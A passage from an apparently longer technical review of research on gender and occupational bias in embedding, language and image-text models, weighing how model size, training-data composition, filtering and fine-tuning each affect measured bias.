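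Suppose a model classifies hair as blond when the sum of its visual evidence and a gender lean is above zero, and the lean is negative for men. For a blond man, a model with good vision might have evidence of +2.0 and a lean of −1.0, for a total of +1.0, and classify him correctly. A model with poor vision might have evidence of +0.5 and a lean of −0.8, for a total of −0.3, and misclassify him. The first model has better worst-group accuracy despite its stronger gender association.

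Filters such as DFN's aim to keep images that match their captions well, which mainly improves the visual evidence. They may leave the association between occupation and gender unchanged or strengthen it.

Pooling the tests probably adds to DFN's high coefficient. In Ghate and colleagues' data, models that performed better on general image tasks also associated flowers (correlation 0.56) and instruments (0.78) more strongly with pleasantness. If a filter makes a model better overall, these harmless associations raise its "bias" coefficient.

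The gender results went in the opposite direction. In two of the four combinations of text and images, better models associated pleasantness less with women and more with men (correlations of −0.51 and −0.27). A coefficient for the gender tests alone could therefore be quite different from 0.61, but the researchers didn't publish one.

The two teams also define filtered data differently. Ghate and colleagues count versions of CommonPool as filtered, while Sarridis and colleagues treat CommonPool as the unfiltered pool from which DataComp was selected. In Ghate and colleagues' results, DataComp has a slightly lower coefficient than CommonPool (0.36 against 0.40). CC12M, the least biased dataset, is also filtered, but with more attention to offensive content and people's names.

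Neither result shows whether filtering would raise or lower the gender gap score of text embedding models. That score measures the association itself, so in this respect it is closer to Ghate's tests than to worst-group accuracy. But a text model has no image that could outweigh the association, so in a CV search, better recognition can help only by making the rest of the match more accurate.

### What regression on released models can show

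Developers tend to combine large models with newer data, finer image detail and longer training, so a correlation with one of these factors may come from another. For example, across all 194 models, those with more parameters did better on CelebA, with a correlation of 0.48. But when Sarridis and colleagues compared models within 11 sets that differed only in the size of the image encoder, the larger model did worse in 16 of 26 comparisons.

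The change of direction doesn't prove that size is harmful. The matched sets leave out many of the weakest models, and size may help more among those. The results also don't change steadily with size. In one set trained on LAION data, UrbanCars accuracy went from 73% to 49%, then to 70% and 78% as the models grew. Each size had only one training run, so some of this variation could be due to chance.

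Matching works better than a plain correlation because it requires no assumption about how the other factors affect the score. But it is limited to the combinations of factors that developers chose to release, and models that match on every listed factor may still differ in an unlisted one, such as the number of passes through the training data.

Regression relies on an assumption to fill the gaps between the available combinations of size and dataset. Ghate's equation adds the effect of the dataset to the effect of size, which assumes that a dataset has the same effect on small and large models. In the earlier example, the spread is 0.05 in every case except for the large model on the second corpus, where it is 0.15. An equation of this form, fitted to equal numbers of all four kinds of model, would give size and the second corpus an effect of 0.05 each, even though neither has any effect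 without the other.

A variable can have an effect even when its coefficient is not significant. Ghate and colleagues found that the equation fitted much better when the effects of model size and dataset size could vary between groups of tests. The average effect of size may therefore be near zero because size strengthens some associations and weakens others. This would fit the language-model results, where the trend with size was clear on some benchmarks and absent on others.

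Based on the regression, a tester can probably guess an unfamiliar CLIP model's pleasantness scores better from its training dataset alone than from its parameter count alone. The regression doesn't establish that retraining the model on another dataset would change its scores by the predicted amount. Testing that would take experiments in which researchers set the size and the corpus themselves.

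## Training the same architecture at several sizes on several corpora

Researchers who train models themselves can test combinations of size and data that developers never released. Two experiments come closest to the question, though neither tested text embedding models. Ali and colleagues trained BERT at four sizes on three corpora. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained image-text models at three sizes on three amounts of data.

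### BERT on Wikipedia and on web text

Ali and colleagues used English Wikipedia, which editors moderate, and CC-100, a mostly unmoderated collection of web pages. Their third corpus combined the two. Training on it alternated between a step on web text and a step on Wikipedia, so Wikipedia made up a far larger share of the training data than of the combined text. They trained twelve models, with 11, 29, 42 or 110 million parameters, for 8,000 steps each.

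They computed the pronoun score for each of the 28 occupations and ignored its sign, so the result measures how far an occupation leans towards either gender. They also took two measurements unrelated to occupations. In the first, each model completed sentences about roughly 50 identity groups, such as Muslim or elderly people, and a separate classifier rated how negative the completions were. In the second, they fine-tuned each model to detect toxic comments and counted how often it flagged harmless sentences that mention one of these groups.

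| Training text | Pronoun gap as size grows | Negative completions as size grows | False alarms after fine-tuning as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | rises slightly | rise, lowest overall | fall |
| Web text | falls | rise, highest overall | fall |
| Both | no steady trend | rise, in between | fall |

The pronoun gap is the only measure that grows or shrinks with model size depending on the corpus. Ali and colleagues write in their introduction that biases before fine-tuning "generally increase with model size" on web text. The negative completions fit that description, but the paper's chart shows the pronoun gap shrinking as models trained on web text get larger.

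As model size increased, the false alarms became less frequent on all three corpora and the differences between groups shrank, although "gay", "queer" and "homosexual" still caused far more false alarms than other terms. Ali and colleagues point out that such error rates depend partly on accuracy, which improves with size. A larger model can therefore treat groups more equally in a finished application even as its associations grow stronger, much as Tal and colleagues found with Winogender. The pronoun gap is probably more relevant than the false alarms to an embedding model used in search, because search ranks texts by their associations without training on a separate task.

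### An effect of size with no single sign

When the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, statisticians call it an interaction. The interaction here is an awkward kind, because the effect changes direction. Ali and colleagues show the pronoun gaps only in a chart, so the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Wikipedia | Web text | Effect of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
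| Large model | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| Effect of size | +0.20 | −0.20 | |

Size affects bias on both corpora, but in opposite directions, so its average effect is zero. A regression that adds the effects of size and corpus, like the one over CLIP models, would therefore miss the effect of size. Someone who tested only small models would wrongly conclude that the corpus doesn't matter.

There is also no longer a simple explanation for the difference between two particular models. The gap is 0.20 lower in the large web model than in the small Wikipedia model. Increasing the size first raises the gap by 0.20, and switching the corpus then lowers it by 0.40. Switching the corpus first leaves the gap unchanged, and increasing the size then lowers it by 0.20. Whether size appears to raise or lower the gap therefore depends on which change is made first.

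Larger models may reproduce their training text more faithfully, which would explain this pattern. Suppose the pronoun gap is 0.95 in Wikipedia text and 0.45 in web text, and small models learn a rough average of 0.70 from either. As models grow, their gap would rise towards 0.95 if trained on Wikipedia and fall towards 0.45 if trained on the web, so the data would determine the direction of the change and model size would determine how large it is. Ali and colleagues suggest something similar for the negative completions, but they didn't test whether small models overestimate the gap in web text.

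### Pronouns and occupations in the two corpora

To look for a cause, Ali and colleagues counted how often each occupation appears with masculine pronouns (he, him, his, himself) and feminine ones (she, her, hers, herself). They then compared the two corpora using log odds, adjusted so that rare combinations don't dominate. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations, for the ten occupations they list. A positive number means the combination is more typical of web text, and a negative number means it is more typical of Wikipedia. An asterisk marks the differences they count as significant.

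| Occupation | With feminine pronouns | With masculine pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| professor | +1.3 | −4.1* |
| teacher | +2.5* | −3.4* |
| painter | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| composer | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| physician | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| model | −1.6* | −1.0 |
| attorney | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| photographer | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| journalist | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| nurse | +2.9* | −0.3 |

Ali and colleagues read this as evidence that Wikipedia contains stronger stereotypes for certain occupations. "Professor" fits that reading, since it appears with masculine pronouns more often in Wikipedia than in web text. But "nurse", the best-known example, appears with feminine pronouns more often in web text, so web text is the more stereotyped corpus for that occupation.

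The clearest pattern is that all ten numbers in the masculine column are negative. Wikipedia has more men in it whatever the occupation, probably because most of its biographies are about men, as Ali and colleagues note. This is more like a similar shift in every occupation than a larger spread between occupations. The pronoun score corrects for a model's general preference for "he", so it should cancel part of the shift. Any remaining shift would still widen the gap for male-leaning occupations, and a measure that ignores the sign can't distinguish it from stereotyping.

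The counts alone also can't explain the trends with size, because models of all four sizes were trained on the same text. They give little support to the paper's suggestion that mixing a moderated source such as Wikipedia into web text might reduce bias. That may work for negative completions, but Wikipedia is the corpus on which the gender gap grew.

### Short training and single runs

Ali and colleagues describe their training as "quite rudimentary", and 8,000 steps is short. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models during training with CrowS-Pairs, which counts how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart. Pythia 1B, a decoder with about a billion parameters, did so in 44% of pairs before training, 52% after 8,000 steps and 56% after the full 143,000. These figures cover all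 kinds of stereotype, and the amount of text per step differs between models. Still, they suggest that the BERT models' training may have stopped while their associations were still forming. The trends could then reflect how quickly models of each size learn stereotypes, and might look different after full training.

The other weakness is that the trends could be due to chance. Ali and colleagues trained every model on the same text in the same order, which removes one source of variation between sizes, but they don't report repeating any run with a different seed. If size had no effect, the gaps of four models would still increase with every step up in size one time in 24. They judged the trends from a chart, and they describe one as slight and say the other "seemingly" happens.

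Yahia and colleagues give a rough idea of how much seeds matter. They tested ten versions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that differ only in seed, and 25 models of about a billion parameters that differ only in pretraining data. They used both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, where a score of 50% is meant to be neutral.

| Gender score | Ten seeds, same data | 25 datasets, one run each |
|---|---|---|
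| CrowS-Pairs, range | 56.9% to 61.3% | 55.0% to 66.6% |
| CrowS-Pairs, standard deviation | 1.3 points | 2.8 points |
| StereoSet, range | 62.8% to 67.5% | 64.3% to 69.8% |
| StereoSet, standard deviation | 1.4 points | 1.7 points |

On CrowS-Pairs, the variance is 4.4 times as large across datasets as across seeds. With this many models, the ratio has to exceed about 2.9 to be significant, so the choice of data clearly mattered on this test. On StereoSet the ratio is only 1.5, and most of the variation could be due to chance. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of models differ in size and design.

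Pythia 1B scored 57.8% on the CrowS-Pairs gender pairs before training and 58.4% after. A score of 58% therefore isn't evidence of a learned stereotype, and differences between models are more informative than a score's distance from 50%.

Yahia and colleagues also found that the effect of a data filter can depend on the text it filters. They compared models trained on a full corpus with models trained on only the 10% of its documents that a quality classifier ranked highest. The filter raised the overall CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points with one web corpus and lowered it by 1.9 with another. Two runs that differ only in their seed would typically be about 1.7 points apart, so the rise is probably real, but the fall may be noise. Single runs can reveal a large effect of the corpus, but confirming an effect as small as the rise on Wikipedia takes repeated runs.

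### A hundred times as much of the same data

Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, then drew random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion. Random sampling changed the amount of data without changing its composition. They trained a base (B), a large (L) and a huge (H) model on each of the three sets, the largest with about 600 million parameters.

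The first gender test measures how often a model matches random ImageNet photos, which mostly depict objects and animals, to "male" rather than "female". An unbiased model would choose "male" about half the time.

| Share labelled "male" | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 83.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| L | 88.2% | 86.4% | 85.5% | 86.7% |
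| H | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% | 86.1% |
| Average | 86.1% | 85.3% | 85.8% | |

All nine models chose "male" in 83% to 88% of cases. The averages for the three amounts of data differ by less than one point, and the averages for the three sizes differ by 2.4 points. With more data, the share of "male" choices rises in the smallest model and falls in the middle one, but this is more likely to be noise than another interaction. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, and in a related experiment the same measure moved by as much as 15 points between checkpoints of a single model.

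This test measures something like a common shift. In the second test, which is closer to measuring occupational bias, Wang and colleagues showed the models photos of men's and women's faces and had them choose between two labels, such as "nurse" and "doctor" or "secretary" and "manager". In the largest model, the associations between gender and occupation were no weaker after training on 100 billion pairs than after 10 billion. The results appear only in charts, so a small change in either direction could go unnoticed.

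It makes sense that more of the same data changes little. Suppose one caption in 100,000 mentions a nurse, and 90% of those describe a woman. A sample of 1 billion pairs contains about 10,000 such captions, and the share of women among them will typically be within 0.3 percentage points of 90%. A sample a hundred times larger would only bring that share closer to 90%. The amount of data could matter for rare occupations. If only one caption in 100 million mentions a farrier, a sample of 1 billion pairs has about ten of them, and the share of women could easily be off by ten percentage points.

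In the same experiment, the extra data didn't weaken the models' gender associations, even though it improved the largest model on another task. That model's accuracy at matching photos to captions in Telugu, which makes up less than 0.04% of the web pages, rose from 4% after training on 1 billion pairs to 35% after 100 billion.

The amount of data here means the number of different pairs in the training set. Training length was the same for every model, at 100 billion pairs counting repeats, so models with the smallest dataset saw each pair about 100 times and models with the largest saw each pair once. A developer who collects more data usually also trains for longer and finds the data in new places, which changes its composition.

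### Composition with the amount held fixed

Both experiments vary model size. Ali and colleagues also changed what the text says, giving every model the same number of training steps, while Wang and colleagues changed the amount of data and kept its make-up constant. Comparing their results suggests that composition matters more than amount, but the comparison is between pronouns in BERT and photo labels in SigLIP.

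A smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues allows a fairer comparison. They trained the L model on three datasets of 5 billion English image-text pairs each. One was unfiltered. They filtered the second with a CLIP model and the third with a classifier they trained themselves, both meant to keep pairs whose image and text match. The table shows how many percentage points the share of "male" labels was from 50%.

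| Dataset | Final checkpoint | Range over five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 31.0 | 28.2 to 36.0 |
| CLIP filter | 14.1 | 11.5 to 26.6 |
| Trained classifier | 35.5 | 35.5 to 40.6 |

At all five checkpoints, the model trained on CLIP-filtered data was the least biased and the one trained on classifier-filtered data was the most biased. The final gap between them was 21 points, whereas training the same L model on 100 times as much data changed the score by 2.7 points. Two filters with nearly the same purpose moved the score in opposite directions, so readers can't infer much about a dataset's effect on bias from a developer's statement that it is "filtered".

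Wang and colleagues also raised seven rare languages, including Telugu and Swahili, to 1% of the data each. This had a smaller effect, lowering the L model's distance from 50% by about three points with all three amounts of data. They hadn't chosen these languages to reduce gender bias.

These results make the composition of the training data the stronger candidate for image-text models, at least for the general lean towards "male". But each result comes from a single run, and Wang and colleagues give no figures for the occupation test on the filtered datasets. They also tested the filters at only one model size, so it's unknown whether the filters would have the same effect on a smaller or larger model.

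### How near the experiments come to text embedding models

Comparable experiments on text embedding models are hard to find. Recent bias tests mostly compare finished models, and which model looks more biased can change even within one study. In the hiring simulation by Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, for example, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large showed a wider gap between men and women than text-embedding-3-small in some set-ups but not all. In one set-up, the gap was 11 points for the large model and 25 for the small one.

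The Ettin models may be the most useful for a controlled test. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) describe them in *Seq vs Seq* and trained them at sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. At each size they trained an encoder and a decoder on the same text, up to 2 trillion tokens, and they published that text. This design varies size and architecture while holding the corpus fixed.

Weller and colleagues tested which pronouns the models chose in Winogender sentences, half of which call for a stereotypically male pronoun and half for a stereotypically female one. Both the encoders and the decoders favoured male pronouns. The male share fell steadily with size in the decoders but moved irregularly in the encoders, which chose neutral pronouns such as "they" more often. The effect of size may therefore depend on the architecture as well as on the corpus. Part of the difference could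 also come from the method, because the encoders filled in a blank while the decoders compared whole sentences. The test measures an overall lean towards one gender, not whether a model treats "nurse" differently from "engineer".

Weller and colleagues also fine-tuned the models for search, making them close to text embedding models. They measured how well these versions find documents, but not their gender associations. Computing gender gap scores for them would take little extra work and show how size affects the gap within one architecture and one corpus. Testing whether that effect changes direction on other text, as it seems to in BERT, would require training the whole series again on a second corpus.

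## Tracing and altering gender associations in the training text

Wikipedia and web text differ in topic and style as well as in how they describe men and women, so comparing models trained on each can't show which difference matters. Other researchers have kept the model fixed and studied the gender associations in the text. Some counted how often occupations appear with gendered words or with pictures of women and men, while others changed the text and retrained the model. These studies used word vectors, language models and image-text models, not text embedding models.

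### From word counts to a gender gap score

The link between text and bias is easiest to follow in GloVe, because a GloVe model learns only from a table of counts. As Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues explain in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), the table records how often each word j appears near each word i. In their own models, "near" meant within eight words. Call this count Xᵢⱼ. Training gives every word a vector w, a second vector u for its role as a neighbour, and two constants b and c, chosen so that

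wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

holds as closely as possible. Write this once for "woman" and once for "man", with an occupation o as the neighbour, and subtract:

(w_woman − w_man) · u_o ≈ log(X_woman,o / X_man,o) − (b_woman − b_man)

A word's two vectors differ only because they start from different random values, so the left side is roughly the occupation's gender gap score before the cosine divides by the vectors' lengths.

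In an invented example, "nurse" appears 400 times near "woman" and 100 times near "man", while "carpenter" appears 50 times near "woman" and 400 times near "man". The natural logarithms of the woman-to-man ratios are 1.39 for "nurse" and −2.08 for "carpenter". If "man" is one and a half times as common as "woman" in the whole corpus, the b terms roughly correct for that by adding 0.41 to both, which gives 1.79 and −1.67. This correction is the same for every occupation, so it affects the common shift but not the spread.

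Real vectors only roughly match the counts because a few hundred dimensions can't store a separate number for every pair of words, so words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. "Midwife" could become associated with women because it shares neighbours with "nurse", even in text that rarely mentions a midwife's gender.

Language models learn from similar statistics, though they don't store a table of counts. BERT, for example, learns to give a higher probability to the pronouns that usually appear before "is a nurse".

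### How well counts predict a model's bias

Yahia and colleagues tested this link in Pythia 1B and another decoder of about the same size, OLMo 2 1B. For each sentence pair in CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, they looked up how strongly the model's own training corpus associates the words that form the stereotype, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(u, v) = log₂( P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) )

This measure is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 if they do so twice as often. The researchers then checked whether the models favoured the stereotyped sentence more often where the corpus also favoured it, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. They found no correlation before training, but a significant one from step 2,000 onwards in both models. In OLMo 2, it stayed fairly stable through the later stages of training. The analysis covers all kinds of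 stereotype, not only gender.

For occupations, the most detailed evidence comes from image-text models. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that an open version of CLIP strongly associated "homemaker" with women, and that a dataset used to train such models contained similar stereotypes. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) extended this to a full dataset of image-caption pairs, detecting about 200 million people in the images and using a classifier to label each person's apparent gender.

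They could then compare two numbers for each of 2,261 social roles and occupations, such as "sailor":

- Bias in the data: among images that show only women or only men and whose caption contains the word, the share that show women.
- Bias in the model: the word's SC-WEAT effect size, with pictures of women and men in place of the gendered words.

In a CLIP model trained on this dataset, the two numbers had a correlation of 0.84 on test pictures from LAION-400M, and of 0.75 and 0.80 on two other sets of pictures. Squaring a correlation gives R², the share of the variation in one number that can be predicted from the other using a straight line. Here it was 0.71, 0.57 and 0.64. Girrbach and colleagues found similar trends in 12 CLIP models and an R² of about 0.64 for two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In summary, they write that co-occurrence in the data predicts 60–70%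 of the models' gender bias.

That R² measures how well the data predict which words lean further towards women within one model. It does not measure the strength of the bias or the share of it that the data cause. If a second model's scores were all twice the first's plus 0.3, its R² would be the same, even though its scores would have a larger spread and a larger common shift. Deployed embedding models differ most in their spread and common shift.

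The unpredicted 30–40% also does not measure what the model adds. Girrbach and colleagues attribute it to indirect co-occurrence, non-linear effects or amplification by the model. Measurement error probably contributes too, since using different test pictures changed R² from 0.57 to 0.71 for the same model. Non-linearity seems to matter little, since curved fits raised R² by only one to three percentage points.

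The labels could also have inflated the correlation. They came from a version of SigLIP, which is similar enough to CLIP that the two might share errors. In a check on 648 images, however, the classifier never labeled someone as a man when the human annotators saw a woman, or the reverse. It did sometimes infer gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

### Removing the most influential articles

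To find out whether the text causes the bias, researchers have to change it. Brunet and colleagues asked how much each article in a corpus contributes to a WEAT score. The direct method is to delete one article, retrain the model and measure the score again, but with 1.4 million articles from the *New York Times* that would take 1.4 million training runs. They estimated the result instead:

1. Count the word pairs in the article and subtract them from the table, which gives new counts X̃.
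2. Estimate how far each word in the test would move if training resumed with the new counts.
3. Compute the WEAT score with the moved vectors and subtract it from the original score.

The second step uses an influence function, a tool from statistics:

w̃ᵢ ≈ wᵢ − (1/V) Hᵢ⁻¹ [∇L(X̃ᵢ, w) − ∇L(Xᵢ, w)]

V is the vocabulary size and L is the loss for word i. The term in brackets is the change in the counts' push on the word's vector. H measures how sharply the loss rises when the vector moves, so a word with many examples barely moves while a rare word moves further. Brunet and colleagues treated the neighbour vectors and the constants as fixed to keep the calculation manageable.

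The researchers then tested the estimates by retraining. The effect of removing one article would be too small to distinguish from random differences between training runs, so they removed sets of 10 to 10,000 articles and retrained five times for each set. They did this with the *New York Times* and Simple English Wikipedia, using two bias tests for each. One test measured how gender was associated with science and the arts, and the other measured how musical instruments and weapons were associated with pleasantness. The estimates predicted the retrained scores with an R² of at least 0.985 in all four combinations of text and test, although they understated the change when a bias reversed direction.

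The gender bias in the *New York Times* model initially had an effect size of 1.14. Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to it, 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the bias. Removing the top 10,000 also cut the bias of a word2vec model from 1.35 to 0.11, even though Brunet and colleagues had chosen those articles using GloVe.

Many of the most influential articles fit expectations. Obituaries of male astronomers raised the bias, and an article about the pay and recognition gap for women in astronomy lowered it. Others contained none of the test's science or arts words, only related ones, and simple word counts don't capture such indirect links. Brunet and colleagues lowered the bias by 40% by removing the ten Wikipedia articles that the influence method picked, but by only 4% when they picked ten using just the change in word-pair statistics.

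The 0.07% figure partly reflects a weakness of WEAT. The test averages over only eight words in each set, and many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their sets. Shifting the vectors of a few rare words can change the whole score. Removing the same articles would probably have less effect on a test with dozens of common occupations.

Only 2 of 36 randomly chosen sets of articles changed a score significantly when removed, both on the test of instruments and weapons in the small Wikipedia corpus. This fits the image-text experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which the choice of filter mattered far more than the amount of randomly sampled data.

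### Changing pronouns late in training

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained language models of several sizes on the same text in the same order, saving copies throughout training. This let them return to a point 7% before the end, replace the masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones, and finish training on otherwise identical data. They did this for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried changing the last 21%.

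They tested the models with CrowS-Pairs and with a version of WinoBias in which the model chooses a pronoun for a person with a given occupation. The change lowered bias on both tests at every model size and only marginally reduced performance on a general test of language modelling. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring the opposite ones.

This design isolates the effect of the pronouns better than comparing two corpora does. But the researchers changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones and not the reverse, so the models may have learned to prefer "she" in general. In a test with equal numbers of stereotypically male and female jobs, a model that always answers "she" scores 50%, which looks unbiased. A general preference for "she" could therefore explain a fall towards 50%, though not the largest model's fall below it.

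The same change in the training text had a larger effect on larger models, which were also more biased on CrowS-Pairs to begin with. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the associations in their text more strongly, stereotyped or not. This fits the BERT experiment by Ali and colleagues, in which increasing model size shifted bias in one direction for models trained on Wikipedia and in the other for models trained on web text. In both cases, the effects of size and data depend on each other. However, Biderman and colleagues do not report repeating their experiment with other random seeds, and they describe the CrowS-Pairs scores during training as noisy.

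### Swapped pronouns and 25 seeds

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) measured how much two models can differ by chance. They trained BERT-base 25 times on Wikipedia and books, changing only the random seed and, with it, the order of the text. For each model, they trained five small classifiers to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and ran them on Winogender sentences covering 60 occupations. Their bias score was the correlation between each occupation's gender lean in the classifiers' predictions and its gender balance in US labour statistics.

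Individual results ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Averaging the five classifiers for each model gave a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation between seeds of 0.11. Differences between the classifiers alone would have produced a standard deviation of 0.05, so most of the variation came from pretraining. Two of the models, which had the same size, architecture and training text, scored 0.37 and 0.57 when retested with 25 classifiers each.

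Sellam and colleagues also tested text in which they randomly swapped masculine and feminine pronouns in both directions. This weakens the link between pronouns and occupations without making either gender more common. They continued training each of the 25 models on the swapped text for 50,000 steps, and separately trained 25 new models on it from the start for two million steps.

| Training text | Average bias correlation |
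|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.42 |
| Ordinary, then 50,000 steps of swapped text | 0.26 |
| Swapped from the start | 0.19 |

The average for ordinary text is slightly below 0.45 here because the researchers also resampled the occupations. The short intervention lowered the correlation by 0.16 (p = 0.001) and barely changed accuracy. Its comparison models had no extra training, so the additional steps could explain part of the drop, though they lengthened training by only 2.5%.

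Starting with swapped text lowered the correlation by a further 0.06, but the change was not significant (p = 0.13). The p-value was 0.005 when the researchers treated the 60 occupations as fixed and allowed only for differences between seeds, so having too few occupations can undermine a result, as can having too few seeds.

The drop of 0.16 is about one and a half times the standard deviation between seeds and smaller than the difference of 0.20 between the two retested models, which had been treated the same way. With 25 models, Sellam and colleagues could detect the effect reliably, but a researcher with one model of each kind might get the order wrong. If both kinds vary equally between seeds, a single BERT trained on swapped text from the start would look more biased than a single ordinary one about 7% of the time. The nine commercial and open models that Rakivnenko and colleagues compared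 each come from a single training run, so some of the differences between them could be due to chance.

A correlation of 0.19 remained even with swapped text. This may be because names and words such as "wife" still indicated gender, and because the classifiers learned their task from ordinary text. With only 60 occupations, a correlation this small could also be due to chance.

### Do models amplify the bias in their text?

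Models often show stronger biases than their training data do. Biderman and colleagues call this bias amplification one of the best-established findings in research on bias in deep learning. Where it occurs, the text can't be the whole explanation for a model's bias.

Some apparent amplification comes from how a model selects its output. If 70% of the sentences about nurses in a corpus use "she", a model could learn that proportion exactly and still output "she" 100% of the time, because it always picks the more likely pronoun. Search can have a similar effect, since a small gap in cosine similarity may determine who fills all of the top ten places.

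Researchers can also mistake indirect associations in the training text for amplification by the model. In Brunet and colleagues' model, the articles that contained none of the test's science or arts words contributed to the bias, but a count of direct co-occurrences would leave them out. The model would then seem to add bias that was already in the text.

Genuine amplification may remain after these corrections, and its importance depends on whether it varies between models. A simple way to picture this is

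bias in the model = k × association in the text

where k is above 1 if the model amplifies. If every model had the same k, any difference in bias would still come from the text. If k is 1 in a small model and 2 in a large one, an association of 0.10 in the same text produces a bias of 0.10 in the first and 0.20 in the second, and size explains the difference. The larger effect of the pronoun change on larger Pythia models suggests that k may grow with size. Biderman and colleagues didn't measure the association in the text, though, so they couldn't compute k. The MultiBERTs show that models can respond differently to the same text even when their sizes are equal.

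A model can't amplify an association that its training text doesn't contain, so the objection doesn't weaken the case that text causes bias. But size, architecture or chance could still explain why two models trained on similar text differ in bias.

### More realistic changes to the text

Experiments that turn every "he" into "she" in the training text, or delete the 10,000 articles that most affect a particular test, show that text can cause bias. Developers are unlikely to alter their training text in these ways for a model they sell, and the experiments don't establish that text accounts for the differences between deployed systems. That would also require the developers' corpora to differ enough in their gender associations, which outsiders can't count for closed models.

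Yahia and colleagues provide newer evidence on more ordinary changes. They compared decoders with about a billion parameters trained on Dolma 1.7, an open corpus, with one or two of its sources left out. The scores cover all kinds of stereotype:

| Corpus | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| Without code | 57.1% | 61.6% |
| Without code and mathematics | 56.5% | 61.6% |
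| Without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| Without FLAN (examples of instructions) | 55.3% | 61.4% |

No change exceeds one percentage point. Across the ten Pythia models that differ only in seed, the standard deviation of the overall score was 1.2 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet, so all the differences could be noise. Leaving out Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but the researchers trained only one model on each version.

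Mixing two corpora also gave no steady trend. The StereoSet score was 61.0%, 61.8%, 61.4%, 63.5% and 61.9% when DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus, made up 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the text. The 75% mixture scored higher than either corpus alone, which could again be chance. Replacing the whole corpus can have a larger effect, as it did across the 25 datasets on the CrowS-Pairs gender pairs.

In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) tried to remove bias from text. They filtered out explicit stereotypes and added copies of sentences with the words for each group swapped, using a language model to keep the grammar and facts intact. This reduced the measured bias in the text. However, when they fine-tuned several language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the edited text, the models did not consistently improve on bias tests.

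Görge and colleagues also warn that many studies ignore the effect of fine-tuning. Researchers who compare a model fine-tuned on debiased text with only the original model may credit the debiasing with a change that fine-tuning on the unaltered text would also have produced. The mixed result from Görge and colleagues doesn't contradict the pretraining experiments, because their models had already learned from far more unaltered text before fine-tuning.

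## How fine-tuning changes the bias of a base model

Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, so it might change a model's gender associations only slightly. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning copies of one model in different ways, which keeps the number of parameters and the pretraining text fixed. Any difference in bias between the copies must then come from the fine-tuning data, the training method or chance. Most of the evidence comes from text embedding models, which are often fine-tuned from a finished embedding model rather than a raw language model.

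### One model, two training methods

Yadav, who works for the recruitment company Randstad, tested six multilingual embedding models. Two, LaBSE and E5-base, had no extra fine-tuning. The other four were E5 models in two sizes, each fine-tuned by either binary classification or distillation. Binary classification trains the model to tell relevant pairs of documents from irrelevant ones. Distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the output of a "teacher" model.

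For the main test, Yadav used 99,000 biographies from Bias-in-Bios and computed a similarity score for each of the 28 occupations:

S(o) = average of cos(m, f) over all men m and all women f in occupation o

Yadav counts a high score as little bias, because it means the model represents men and women in the same job similarly. S is closer to a measure of gender leakage and, unlike the gender gap score, doesn't show whether "nurse" is nearer to "woman" than "carpenter" is. The table gives the averages over the 28 occupations.

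| | E5-base | E5-large |
|---|---|---|
| No extra fine-tuning | 0.776 | not tested |
| Binary classification | 0.764 | 0.719 |
| Distillation | 0.599 | 0.585 |

Distillation lowered E5-base's score by 0.177 (p below 10⁻⁸), while binary classification lowered it by only 0.012 (p = 0.218). Yadav concludes that the fine-tuning method affects bias, and that the evidence is against using distillation when low bias is a goal.

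Yadav compared the fine-tuned large models with E5-base, so the differences between them reflect both size and fine-tuning. Comparing the fine-tuned models with each other avoids this problem. The scores for binary classification and distillation differ by 0.164 in the base size and 0.134 in the large size. Moving from base to large lowers the score by 0.045 with binary classification and 0.015 with distillation. The fine-tuning method therefore affects this score much more than size does, but the score may not measure gender bias.

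### A lower score without more bias

S falls when a model moves men's biographies away from women's, but it also falls when the model moves all biographies away from each other. An invented example shows the difference:

| Average cosine between | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| two men | 0.780 | 0.601 |
| two women | 0.780 | 0.601 |
| a man and a woman | 0.776 | 0.599 |

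The last row falls by 0.177, as in Yadav's result, but the gap between same-gender and mixed-gender pairs halves from 0.004 to 0.002. Yadav doesn't report the similarities within each gender, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

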